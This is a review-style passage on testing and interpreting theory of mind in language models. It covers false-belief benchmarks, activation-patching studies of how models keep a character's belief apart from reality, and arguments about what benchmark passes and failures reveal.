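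This model could follow objects in other stories, identifying an object's final location 89.6% of the time in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026). Models with about 70 billion parameters were almost perfect, while people with limited time to read scored 75% to 79%. These stories differ from the ones about David and Marta, so the comparison is loose. But the pattern resembles the memory network's results on ToMi, where the network answered the control questions almost perfectly but usually gave the object's real location when asked about a character's false belief.

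Rivière and colleagues focused on OLMo 2 13B, the best model in their study. They asked it where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in the first location and who moved it to the second. Its accuracy on the two location questions generally rose earlier than its accuracy on beliefs and ended up higher. Since the right answers to those two questions always differ, the model couldn't do well on both by favouring one location. Unlike the networks that failed the memory questions in the 2018 benchmark, it could identify both the object's original location and its final one.

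The model did much worse at keeping the two characters apart. When asked who had put the wine in the garage, it tended to favour Marta, who had only moved it later. It also favoured Marta when asked who had moved the wine to the fridge. The second answer is correct, but favouring Marta for both questions doesn't show that the model can distinguish her actions from the other character's.

The model also had trouble with Marta's own belief. She put the wine in the fridge herself, so she always knows where it is. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model gave "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". The gap was wider when David had missed the move, although what David saw doesn't affect what Marta knows. Testing only David's beliefs would have hidden these errors, so it still matters to ask about both characters, as ToMi does.

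The word "thinks" had a strong effect on David's beliefs too. These are averages over the main stage of training:

| Ending | False belief, correct | True belief, correct |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 50.3% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 78.1% |

After "thinks", the model chose the original place 67.5% of the time when David had missed the move and 49.7% of the time when he had seen it. David's knowledge changed this rate by only about 18 points, and much of the 67.5% came from a general preference for the original place. With the other ending, the shift was less than 8 points. These averages include early copies of the model. Later training to follow instructions greatly improved its answers about false beliefs with the other ending.

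*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) extends the check to every belief in a story. A model must list what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters. In their example, a model correctly answers that Bob will look for a ball in the box, where he last saw it, but wrongly reports that Bob thinks Alice believes it is in the basket. On 895 stories, the best model scored 61.6% on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the reference lists, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model. The researchers had first checked its work against human annotations for 21 other stories.

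### What someone believed before

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, give models a counterpart to the children's memory question by asking what a person used to believe. In one test conversation, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes the restaurant takes same-day bookings. The manager then explains that it needs 24 hours' notice. The model has to state what Alex believed before the explanation, what he believes after it, or when his belief changed.

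Nguyen and colleagues had a language model play both people in each conversation and planned the changes of belief in advance. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%:

| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| When did the belief change? | 67.5% |
| What does the person believe after the change? | 63.9% |
| What does one person think the other believes? | 47.2% |
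| False belief | 44.7% |
| What did the person believe before the change? | 27.7% |

The models could often find the change but not the belief that came before it. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 12.1% of the questions about earlier beliefs correctly, less than half the score expected from guessing, so it must have been biased toward certain wrong options. In the restaurant example, one of the wrong options is the new belief, and a model that confused the old belief with the new one would choose it.

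This looks like the failure on the memory questions in the 2018 benchmark, but the cause can't be quite the same. The entity network overwrote its memory as it read, so it could permanently lose an earlier location. A language model can refer back to the whole conversation when it answers. If the conversation reveals the old belief, the model has to find it and keep it separate from the new one. In that respect it resembles the memory network, which still had the right sentence in its memory but often retrieved a different one.

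There are reasons to be careful with the 27.7%. Language models wrote the conversations and checked that the questions had answers, and no people took the test, so some of the 340 questions about earlier beliefs may be unclear or unanswerable. The models tested were also far from the strongest of 2026. The best on these questions, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 40.9%.

A simple control would be to cut off each conversation just before the change and ask what the person believes at that point. If accuracy rose sharply, the later text would be causing the errors, much as other episodes did for the memory network. If accuracy stayed low, the questions would be the more likely cause. Nguyen and colleagues don't report such a test.

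## Inside language models: how belief and reality are kept apart

Researchers can't tell from a test score how a model keeps Sally's belief apart from the milk's real location, or why it confuses an old belief with a new one. If a model's weights are public, they can change part of its internal state and check whether the answer changes. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with stories about belief, and each found evidence that the model stores several values as it reads and selects one when it reaches the question.

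### One swap

A transformer gives each token a vector, which every layer updates. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector from the token being updated, and a key vector and a value vector from that token and each earlier one. As in the memory network, a softmax turns the matches between the query and the keys into weights, and the head updates the token's vector using the weighted sum of the value vectors.

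Activation patching replaces part of this internal state with the same part from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the vectors, then runs the second prompt twice, first normally and then with the vector at one layer and position replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that vector was enough to change it; otherwise, the relevant information was somewhere else. Repeating the swap at every layer and position shows where the information is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including interchange intervention and causal tracing.

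A swap supports a stronger conclusion than an attention map, which shows where a head read from but not whether that information affected the answer. Burns and colleagues, for example, could have taken the memory network's query after it read "Sally exited the kitchen" and put it into a true-belief story. If the answer had changed from the pantry to the fridge, they would have known that the departure affected it.

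The Paris result doesn't show what the vector contained. It could have been the word "Paris", the name of the tower or anything else that leads to the same answer. To find out, researchers need a swap where the answer would differ depending on which of these the vector contained.

### The first drink and the second

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalToM, a set of stories written for such swaps. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt's instructions limit characters' beliefs to actions they performed or could observe, so the answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". Some versions add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions."

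Of the 15 models tested, only three scored above 80% both with and without these added sentences. The main experiments used one of the three, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 92% and 95%. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model answers "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" by using labels for the order in which things appear:

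1. While reading the story, it labels Carla as the second character, the cup as the second object and coffee as the second drink. It stores all three labels in the vector for "coffee".
2. At the question, it copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the final token. Attention matches them with the labels stored at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
3. Attention then uses "second drink" to find the word itself, "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

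To test the last step, they used another story in which the order is reversed and the drinks are new. Carla now comes first and fills the cup with tea. They took the vector at the final token of this story and put it into the original one. The predicted answer depends on what the vector contains:

| Content of the swapped vector | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The word "tea" | Tea |
| A label meaning "the first drink" | Beer |
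| Nothing that affects the answer | Coffee |

Swapping the vector at any layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer". Neither story has that answer on its own, and the second story doesn't mention beer. The vector must therefore have contained something that picked out the first drink in whichever story the model was reading. After layer 56, the same swap gave "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the model had retrieved the word.

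For the binding lookback, the researchers reversed the two sentences of the original story, so that "coffee" came first and "beer" second. They then replaced each word's vector in the original story with its vector from the reversed story. This exchanged the words' labels without changing the words themselves. When asked about Carla's cup, the model tended to answer "beer", most reliably when the vectors were replaced at layers 33 to 38.

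Another experiment changed the labels at the characters and objects. This change alone had little effect, as the hypothesis predicts, because the labels stored with the drinks and those used by the question changed together and still matched. When the researchers also held the drinks' vectors fixed, the labels no longer matched in the same way, and the answer switched to the other drink.

The model seems to use a third lookback for sentences about who can observe whom. The researchers swapped in vectors from a story in which the character could see the other's action, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Swapping only the vectors of the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and swapping only those of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither swap worked alone, but swapping both did.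 This would happen if the sentence and the question held matching labels at those layers, since changing only one would break the match. The evidence suggests that the model uses this match to retrieve the label of the character being observed, but this is less certain.

These experiments explain how a model keeps track of who knows what, but CausalToM contains no false beliefs. Nobody moves or replaces a drink, so a character either has a true belief about a container or has none. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the swaps on BigToM, which includes false beliefs. A vector from an unrelated story changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the other candidate in the story, at nearly the same layers as in CausalToM. They call this evidence preliminary. The labels also occupied different parts of the vectors in the two datasets, which they leave to future work to explain.

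### One store for belief and reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used test items in which a character's belief conflicts with reality. A typical item reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The order of the two sentences varies, so the model can't succeed by always repeating the last colour.

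The first step was to find the smallest models that can work out a belief from what a character saw. In one item, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Three models with about 3 billion parameters could not answer reliably in both painting orders, while three with 7 billion could. The difference was partly due to prompting. With four examples in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 87% whichever painter came last. But similar examples did not teach it to separate a stated belief from a conflicting reality. On that task, it learned to rely on sentence order instead.

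To find where a model stores the colour, Steele and colleagues swapped only part of a vector. If $P$ projects onto a few chosen directions, the new vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_{\text{donor}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{original}}$$

so everything outside those directions stays the same. A training procedure chose the directions that best moved the answer to the donor's colour, and the researchers tested them on items left out of training.

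Directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, with 89% to 95% of their effect on belief. For directions trained on reality and tested on belief, the figure was slightly lower in one model, OLMo-2-7B, at 85%. The result also held when the researchers replaced the colours with materials. The store thus uses the same format for believed and real values, although the two colours are at different places in the text. This half of the finding isn't very surprising, since "blue" names the same colour whether it is the believed colour or the real one.

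A simple classifier could still use a colour word's vector to classify the word as coming from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, with perfect accuracy in one model at layers 1 to 28. The directions that controlled the colour did not depend on this information, so reading information out of a network doesn't show how the network uses it.

### A selector at the question

The difference between belief and reality appeared at the end of the question. When the prompt ended with just "The cup is", the models tended to give the real colour. Steele and colleagues then took part of a vector from a separate text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, and put it into the final token.

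Suppose the cup is really red, Anna believes it is blue, and the object in the other text is green. The answer would become "green" if the swapped part contained a colour, or "blue" if it contained an instruction to use the believed value. In every test, the model gave the believed colour from the story it was asked about. A similar swap from a text about reality changed answers about belief to the real colour.

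The selectors for belief and reality were largely separate. Using one in place of the other never produced more than 28% of the effect, and the two sets of directions were close to perpendicular. Removing the selectors also disrupted ordinary runs that involved no other text. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief selector cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the reality selector cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model normally uses these directions, and that training did not simply find an artificial way to control it.

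One control failed in the Qwen models. Adding the belief selector to a question already about belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to vectors that differ slightly from those the model normally produces.

They also compared stated beliefs with beliefs that the model had to infer, a distinction that Grant and colleagues built into their 2017 templates. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about what a character saw changed a stated belief in at most 5%. But in the models without instruction training, directions trained on either kind of belief had 74% to 97% as much effect on the other kind. The models thus arrived at the two kinds of belief differently but stored them in largely the same way.

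Second-order beliefs seem to use the same store as first-order beliefs but a different selector. In one instruction-trained model, directions trained on first-order beliefs kept 90% of their original effect when used to control second-order answers. In another model, the selector for each order had no effect on questions about the other. Both results need repeating, since each comes from a single model.

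### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

A selector that works for beliefs may also work for anything else that can differ from the present state of the world. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared beliefs with photographs and computer code:

| | Keeps the old value | Has the new value |
|---|---|---|
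| Belief | Alice drives away before Bob moves a food truck | Alice sees Bob move the truck |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it | Someone photographs it after the move |
| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes |

In Python, the first command copies a list, and the copy stays the same when the original changes. The second makes `b` another name for the same list. Asking for an item in `b` is therefore like asking where Alice thinks the truck is, although the code involves no people, places or perception.

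The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads. Sahin and colleagues ran the model on pairs of stories. One head at a time, they replaced the output at the final token of the first story with the same head's output from the second. In one kind of pair, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in the first story, and Alice misses the move. In the second, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, and she sees it. The correct answer to both is Elm Avenue. If a head encodes whether her belief is out of date, replacing its output should shift the first answer towards Juniper Lane, where the truck is in that story. The heads with the strongest effects of this kind were at layers 29 to 35.

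In another kind of pair, both beliefs were true or both were false, and only the correct answer changed. The heads that mattered most were in later layers, 36 to 46. When both properties changed at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98 across all heads. Sahin and colleagues conclude that the earlier heads detect a divergence from the current world and the later ones retrieve the answer. A second model, Gemma-2-27B-it, gave similar results for the stories.

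The heads that detected divergence in the belief stories were mostly the same ones as in the other tasks. Across all 1,920 heads, with negative effects set to zero, the correlation between heads' effects was 0.90 for belief and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for belief and photographs. Most heads have almost no effect in any task, so these figures mainly show that the few important heads are the same. They don't show that those heads carry the same signal.

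To test the signal, the researchers took the average difference between the heads' outputs for old and new values in one task and added it to the heads' outputs in another. They measured the effect in logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. On belief questions, the signal from belief stories moved the scores 20.9 logits further towards the other answer than a random change of the same size did. The signal from photographs moved them by 23.2, and the signal from code by 15.6. Even the smallest shift multiplies the odds of the other answer by about 6 million. Transfer from belief stories to code was weaker, with the belief signal having only 36% of the effect of the code signal on code questions.

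### When attention moves and the answer does not

Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the divergence signal directs the later heads to a location. Just before most of those heads, they added or subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories, at four times its normal strength. In false-belief stories, the heads originally attended more to the truck's old location, but after the subtraction they attended more to its current one. Adding the difference in true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

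The answers changed much less:

| | Correct before | Correct after | Gave the other location |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 96.9% | 94.2% | 5.3% |
| True belief | 92.9% | 64.4% | 31.1% |

In the false-belief stories, most of the attention to the two locations went to the wrong one, yet the model gave the right answer 94% of the time. The attention map alone would have led a reader to predict wrong answers. This result, from a much larger network, supports the objection to Burns and colleagues' use of attention weights as an explanation.

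Attention still carried some of the signal's influence. The scores for the two answers moved towards each other even when the top answer stayed the same. Restoring the later heads' original queries undid 21% of that movement in the false-belief stories and 58% in the true-belief ones, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads at the same layers. The rest of the influence must have reached the answer in other ways.

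### Is any of this machinery specific to belief?

The results from photographs and code are strong evidence that the model uses some general-purpose components to answer false-belief questions, but weaker evidence that no other component is specific to belief. Both stories in each belief pair come with a question about a character's belief, so a head that only detected this type of question would have the same output in both. Swapping that output would change nothing, and the method would miss the head. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has other components that it uses only for belief questions.

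The belief selector is a better place to look, because Steele and colleagues found it by comparing questions about belief with questions about reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion paper, tested whether a selector trained on one kind of context also works for others. The contexts included beliefs, paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. Their measure of transfer is

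$$\frac{\text{effect on another context} - \text{effect of random directions}}{\text{effect on the original context} - \text{effect of random directions}}$$

so it is 0 if the selector does no better than random directions and 1 if it works as well as in its original context. The averages for three models were 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89. Belief was no more separate from the other contexts than they were from each other.

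All three models had only about 3 billion parameters, and the belief study had found that models of that size don't reliably keep belief and reality apart. The companion experiments therefore show that small models represent phrases like "Alice believes" and "in the painting" in a similar way. To show that the ability to handle false beliefs is equally general, researchers would need to repeat the test on the larger models that have it.

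### Where the three accounts agree and differ

All three studies used a swap for which the hypothesis predicts an answer that neither text would have produced alone:

| Study | Answer to the original text | Answer to the other text | Predicted after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Coffee | Tea | Beer |
| Steele and colleagues | Red | Green | Blue |
| Sahin and colleagues | Elm Avenue | Elm Avenue | Juniper Lane |

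In the first two studies, the model gave the predicted answer. In the third, swapping a single head moved the scores towards the predicted answer. These results show that the final token carries information about which value to retrieve, separately from the value itself.

The studies disagree about the form of that information. Steele and colleagues found separate selectors for belief and reality, and explicitly rejected the idea of one control with two settings. Sahin and colleagues could push answers either way by adding or subtracting the same signal, which looks very much like a single control. Both could be right, because Steele and colleagues compared a question about Anna's belief with a question about the world, while Sahin and colleagues compared true and false beliefs, always asking about Alice.

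Another difference is that the final token carries a label for order, such as "first drink", in Prakash and colleagues' account, and a signal to use the old value in Sahin and colleagues' account. Sahin and colleagues' belief and photograph stories can't distinguish these accounts, because the old location is always the first one mentioned. They controlled for this in the Python task, where the heads' effects remained about as large when the correct answer was at the same position in both programs. The belief stories need a similar control, which could mention the locations in reverse order: "Bob drove the truck to Juniper Lane from Elm Avenue, where Alice had seen it."

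Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal selects the old or the current value and a lookback then finds the word. Both groups studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so researchers should be able to test this by changing the divergence signal and checking whether the order label changes with it.

### Comparison with the memory network

None of these papers discusses memory networks, but their mechanisms have close counterparts in one:

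| Memory network | Language model |
|---|---|
| Question vector $u$ | Query at the final token |
| Sentence vector $m_i$, used to find a sentence | Key of an earlier token |
| Content vector $c_i$ | Value vector of an earlier token |
| Position vector | Order label, such as "second character" |
| Second read, using what the first retrieved | Answer lookback, using the label from the binding lookback |

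The main difference is that the memory network stores a vector for each sentence that reflects only that sentence, whereas a transformer's vector for each token also takes in information from earlier tokens. The transformer's vector for "pantry" can therefore reflect Sally's absence before the question arrives.

Distractors should also disrupt the order labels less than they disrupt the memory network's position vectors, because an extra sentence near the end of a story doesn't change which character came first.

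The selector at the question resembles the attention step that chose between the characters' memories in the multiple-observer model, but the language models do not seem to need separate memories. They store believed and real values in the same format and use labels or selectors to find the right one. This suggests that the memory network mainly lacked usable information about who saw what. Adding words such as "seen by Anne" to the memory network's input sentences would be closer to what the language models do than giving each character a separate memory.

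The comparison is limited because the texts often state who can observe whom. Sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" and "Carol sees Anna but not Ben" give the model much of the information that Grant and colleagues gave their network as a matrix. Some of Sahin and colleagues' stories are closer to the Sally-Anne test. In one, Sarah goes downstairs for coffee, and a librarian moves her book while she is away. None of the three studies traced how a model infers from such a departure that the character missed the move.

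### Simple stories and correct answers

Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that with only two possible answers, it is hard to tell a precise pointer from a general push towards one of them. Prakash and colleagues tried stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks. Their models could handle these when nobody observed anyone else, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used the same two lookbacks. When the stories included sentences about who could observe whom, none of the models answered consistently, so the researchers could not study the visibility lookback in those stories.

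The choice of examples also affects what patching finds. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of altering the input and measuring the result can lead to different conclusions. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the dataset and the pair of inputs also matter. All three belief studies used a few templates with regular wording, so they may have found methods that the models use only for stories of that kind.

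They also measured a single word of output. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues gave a model a coloured object and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Changing the directions that controlled the reported colour changed the report every time, but never changed who received the object. In a second model, however, the recipient changed 49% of the time. If beliefs work in the same way, the directions that control a model's answer about what Sally thinks may not control its prediction of where she will look.

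Studying only correct answers leaves out cases where the mechanism fails. You and colleagues examined correct and wrong answers to HopToM's nested questions in two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of the story at a time, and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. When that answer was correct, blocking the paragraph that settled the question made the answer about 18 million times less likely in Gemma and 180,000 times less likely in Qwen. Blocking random paragraphs made little difference.

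Many wrong answers would have been correct for a shorter question. When asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is, for example, a model might give the place where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is. The paragraph that answered the shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of these errors for Gemma and 90% for Qwen. Hiding the paragraph that the models should have used changed the probability of the wrong answer by about 1% in Gemma and at most 14% in Qwen. The models had based these answers on specific evidence about the wrong belief.

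## What a pass or a failure can show

Researchers have judged most of these models by their answers alone, but the benchmarks' creators made modest claims about what those answers can show. Nematzadeh and colleagues called their 2018 dataset a diagnostic tool and wrote that good performance on such toy tasks "is not sufficient for reasoning capabilities". Le and colleagues thought that solving ToMi would demonstrate some ability to reason about false beliefs, but they considered this only a prerequisite for a full theory of mind, which would eventually need testing in real-world situations.

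Both groups defend artificial stories as a way to isolate reasoning. When every sentence is simple and regular, a wrong answer is unlikely to come from misreading the language. Le and colleagues add that asking about a story avoids complications found in other tests, such as game theory and interaction between several agents. They concede that this reasoning ability would be much weaker on real text, where a system must also work out who "she" is, handle ambiguous words and use common sense.

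If success were strictly necessary for a theory of mind, any failure would show that a model lacks one. But ToMi's wrong labels would make even a perfect reasoner fail many stories, so the prerequisite can only be the ability, and a score is uncertain evidence of it. Bayes' rule gives the weight of that evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{ability} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{no ability} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{ability})}{P(\text{no ability})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{ability})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{no ability})}$$

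Here are two cases with invented numbers:

| Test | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with no practice | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.61 |
| Easy, after training on its templates | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.50 |

A pass on the hard test is strong evidence that the subject has the ability, while a failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A pass on the easy test is almost no evidence, because subjects without the ability usually pass too. Le and colleagues showed with a rule-based solver that the 2018 benchmark is close to the easy test.

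### When a model passes

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that "having" a theory of mind can mean that a model infers the same mental states from actions as people do, or that it also uses the same computation to infer them. Most studies that credit language models with a theory of mind provide evidence of matching inferences, while most that deny it look for signs of a different computation, so both groups of studies can be right.

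They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which a child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching its own forehead counts as recognising itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for children.

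The robot example also shows that a test can be valid for one kind of subject and invalid for another, because different kinds of subject can pass without the ability in different ways. This answers a dilemma that Michal Kosinski posed and *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats: we must either accept the tests and credit language models with a theory of mind, or deny that they have one and reconsider the tests.

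Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, see less need to ask about the computation because they define a capability by the problem it solves. They write that if a model predicts people perfectly from something that merely correlates with their beliefs, the lack of an explicit theory has no practical consequence. This is hard to dispute if the correlation holds in every situation the model will encounter, but a test covers only a few of them. For example, the word "exited" would stop predicting the second-order answer if a story had Sally leave after the move. So even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to ask how a model gets its answers.

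Hu and colleagues describe a less obvious shortcut. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. A version in which Anne watches the move would expose this shortcut, because the model would still answer "kitchen".

Hu and colleagues also warn about "training away", in which a company updates a model on the examples it failed. They compare this to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a table. Adding an entry after each mistake raises the program's score without changing its method. New test items don't solve this if the company can train on those too, so they recommend testing models whose weights are fixed and preferably public. Public weights also let researchers examine a model's internal variables, although researchers still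 need a definition of theory of mind to decide which variables count.

### Does belief need a mechanism of its own?

Psychologists have long used a control task that resembles the false-belief test but doesn't involve belief. Someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what is in the photograph. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, report that three-year-olds fail both this task and the Sally-Anne test.

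Three-year-olds also fail a task that doesn't involve beliefs or any other representation. An experimenter puts a marble in a box, then hides the box and a basket behind a screen. In front of the screen, the experimenter puts another marble in a copy of the box and moves it to a copy of the basket. The child then has to say where the hidden marble is. Three-year-olds could therefore fail the Sally test because they have a general difficulty setting aside what is in front of them.

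Older autistic children pass both control tasks but fail the false-belief test, which Bloom and German take as a sign of a specific problem with beliefs. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports a similar pattern for photographs and beliefs in deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, but notes that the children in both groups were at least two years older. The argument from autism is also contested. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) rejects the general claim that this argument is often used to support.

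*Social cognitive impairment and autism* describes a wider disagreement over whether people have an innate system dedicated to mental states or develop an understanding of false beliefs from general abilities, such as working memory and the ability to suppress a response. Brain imaging gives the first view some support. *Taking common ground into account* found more activity in several regions when adults dealt with false beliefs than when they dealt with outdated photographs.

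However, the two kinds of story also differ in whether they involve an error about the present. In an example from *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, Julia thinks an ice-cream van is at the lake when it has gone to the town hall, so she is wrong about where it is now. A photograph of the van at its earlier stop correctly shows where it was. An outdated sign or map is a closer match to a false belief, since it gives wrong information about the present. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* describes a set of control stories that includes signs and maps as well as photographs.

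If the general view is right, people also handle false beliefs with mental processes that serve other purposes. Finding that a language model uses largely the same attention heads for beliefs, photographs and copied Python lists would therefore be no reason to deny that it understands beliefs. A belief, unlike a photograph, changes when the person holding it looks again, and it guides what that person does next. Failure to track either of these would be a better reason to deny that the model understands beliefs.

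### When a model fails

The photograph results fall under the first of Bloom and German's two reasons, that passing takes more than a theory of mind. The child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally couldn't see the move, remember both places and understand that the question is where she will look, not where she should. Even a child who knows that beliefs can be false has to override the useful assumption that they are true. Three-year-olds often pass with simpler questions or memory aids, but such changes lower the age of success by only about six months to a year.

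The second reason is that theory of mind includes more than understanding false beliefs. In one experiment, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf, and later needed a parent's help to get it. They named the toy and pointed to its place more often if the parent had been absent when it was put there. A false-belief test would not detect this sensitivity to what a parent knows. Bloom and German conclude that passing the test is informative, but failing it may not be.

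Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, contrasts empiricists, who think children acquire the concept of belief at around four, with nativists, who think younger children already have it but can't yet cope with the task. Perner, Lang and Kloo, in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, tested one part of the nativist case. Children who do well on false-belief tests also tend to do well on tests of self-control, perhaps because predicting a mistaken action requires self-control. If so, the correlation should be weaker when children explain the action instead of predicting it. Among 56 children aged three to six, the correlation with a card-sorting task was 0.65 for both prediction and explanation. The demands of prediction therefore don't seem to explain the correlation, though a correlation can't show whether the children who failed lacked the concept.

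A network's failure has at least as many possible causes as a pass. When Nematzadeh and colleagues shortened the memory network's memory, it went from failing the Sally-Anne question in ToM to nearly solving it, much as some three-year-olds pass a simplified test. Other failures came from distractors, an unstated rule about what a returning character can see, and wrong labels. Researchers can check each cause by changing it alone and keeping the belief question. But simplifying a test can also let a network pass by using a shortcut, as the shorter memory may have done.

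When a test is made harder, a model can fail it for reasons other than poor reasoning about beliefs. Ullman's story about a transparent bag of popcorn, for example, also tests knowledge of transparency. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, cite a later experiment in which people also did worse on such altered stories, though language models did even worse.

Researchers have found that wording can also mislead. In one published item, the label on a hard drive reads "video files", but the drive contains only audio. An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The story introduces the label with the words "Yet, confusingly", which suggest to a reader that somebody will be confused, but the expected answer is that nobody is. Children who watch a puppet play don't get this kind of hint.

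Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the other abilities a test demands, add controls for them, and measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. For example, people got 82.7% of Trott and colleagues' passages right, so a model with the same score would seem deficient only if researchers assumed that people make no mistakes.

### Comparing a network with a child

A child in a false-belief experiment usually hears a few stories without having practised on them, while the networks of 2017 to 2021 were trained on thousands. A child who passes must therefore be using an ability learned elsewhere, but a network may have learned only what it needed to answer questions about those stories. It is fairer to test a network on a kind of story left out of its training, or to test a language model without further training. However, Trott and colleagues note that such language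 models learn from orders of magnitude more language than most people encounter in a lifetime.

The control questions work the same way for children and networks, but a network's score can't be converted into a child's age. Bloom and German observe that typical three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail the false-belief test but, in their view, differ greatly in conversation and pretend play. If children with the same score can differ this much, describing a language model as performing like a six-year-old reveals little about what else it can do.

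A model's results are more informative when its order of difficulty differs from people's. People find second-order questions harder than first-order ones, but the memory network scored higher on the second-order questions, which suggests that it wasn't answering them as people do. This alone doesn't show that it ignored beliefs, because a program that kept a perfect record of every character's beliefs would answer both kinds equally well, and that also differs from the human pattern. The better evidence that the network ignored beliefs is that its scores vary with the number of distinctions the answer key requires.

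If a model did worse on second-order stories than on first-order ones, as people do, that wouldn't prove much by itself. Second-order stories are often longer, so a model that merely lost track of long stories would also do worse on them.

### Predicting a move and responding to it

Riemer and colleagues object that nearly all of these tests measure only "literal theory of mind", the ability to predict what others will do. They distinguish this from "functional theory of mind", the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. We assume that people who have one ability also have the other.

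To separate them, Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player misses by not playing the best response:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t^{*}$ is the reward for the best response in round $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward the player got. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who chooses at random gets 0 on average, while the best response gets 1, so the player's average regret is 1 per round.

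| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 predicted the partner's move 92% of the time but played only slightly better than chance. The DeepSeek model, which reasons in writing before it acts, played almost perfectly although its predictions were poor. But its regret rose to 0.906 against a partner with a changing, tit-for-tat style of play.

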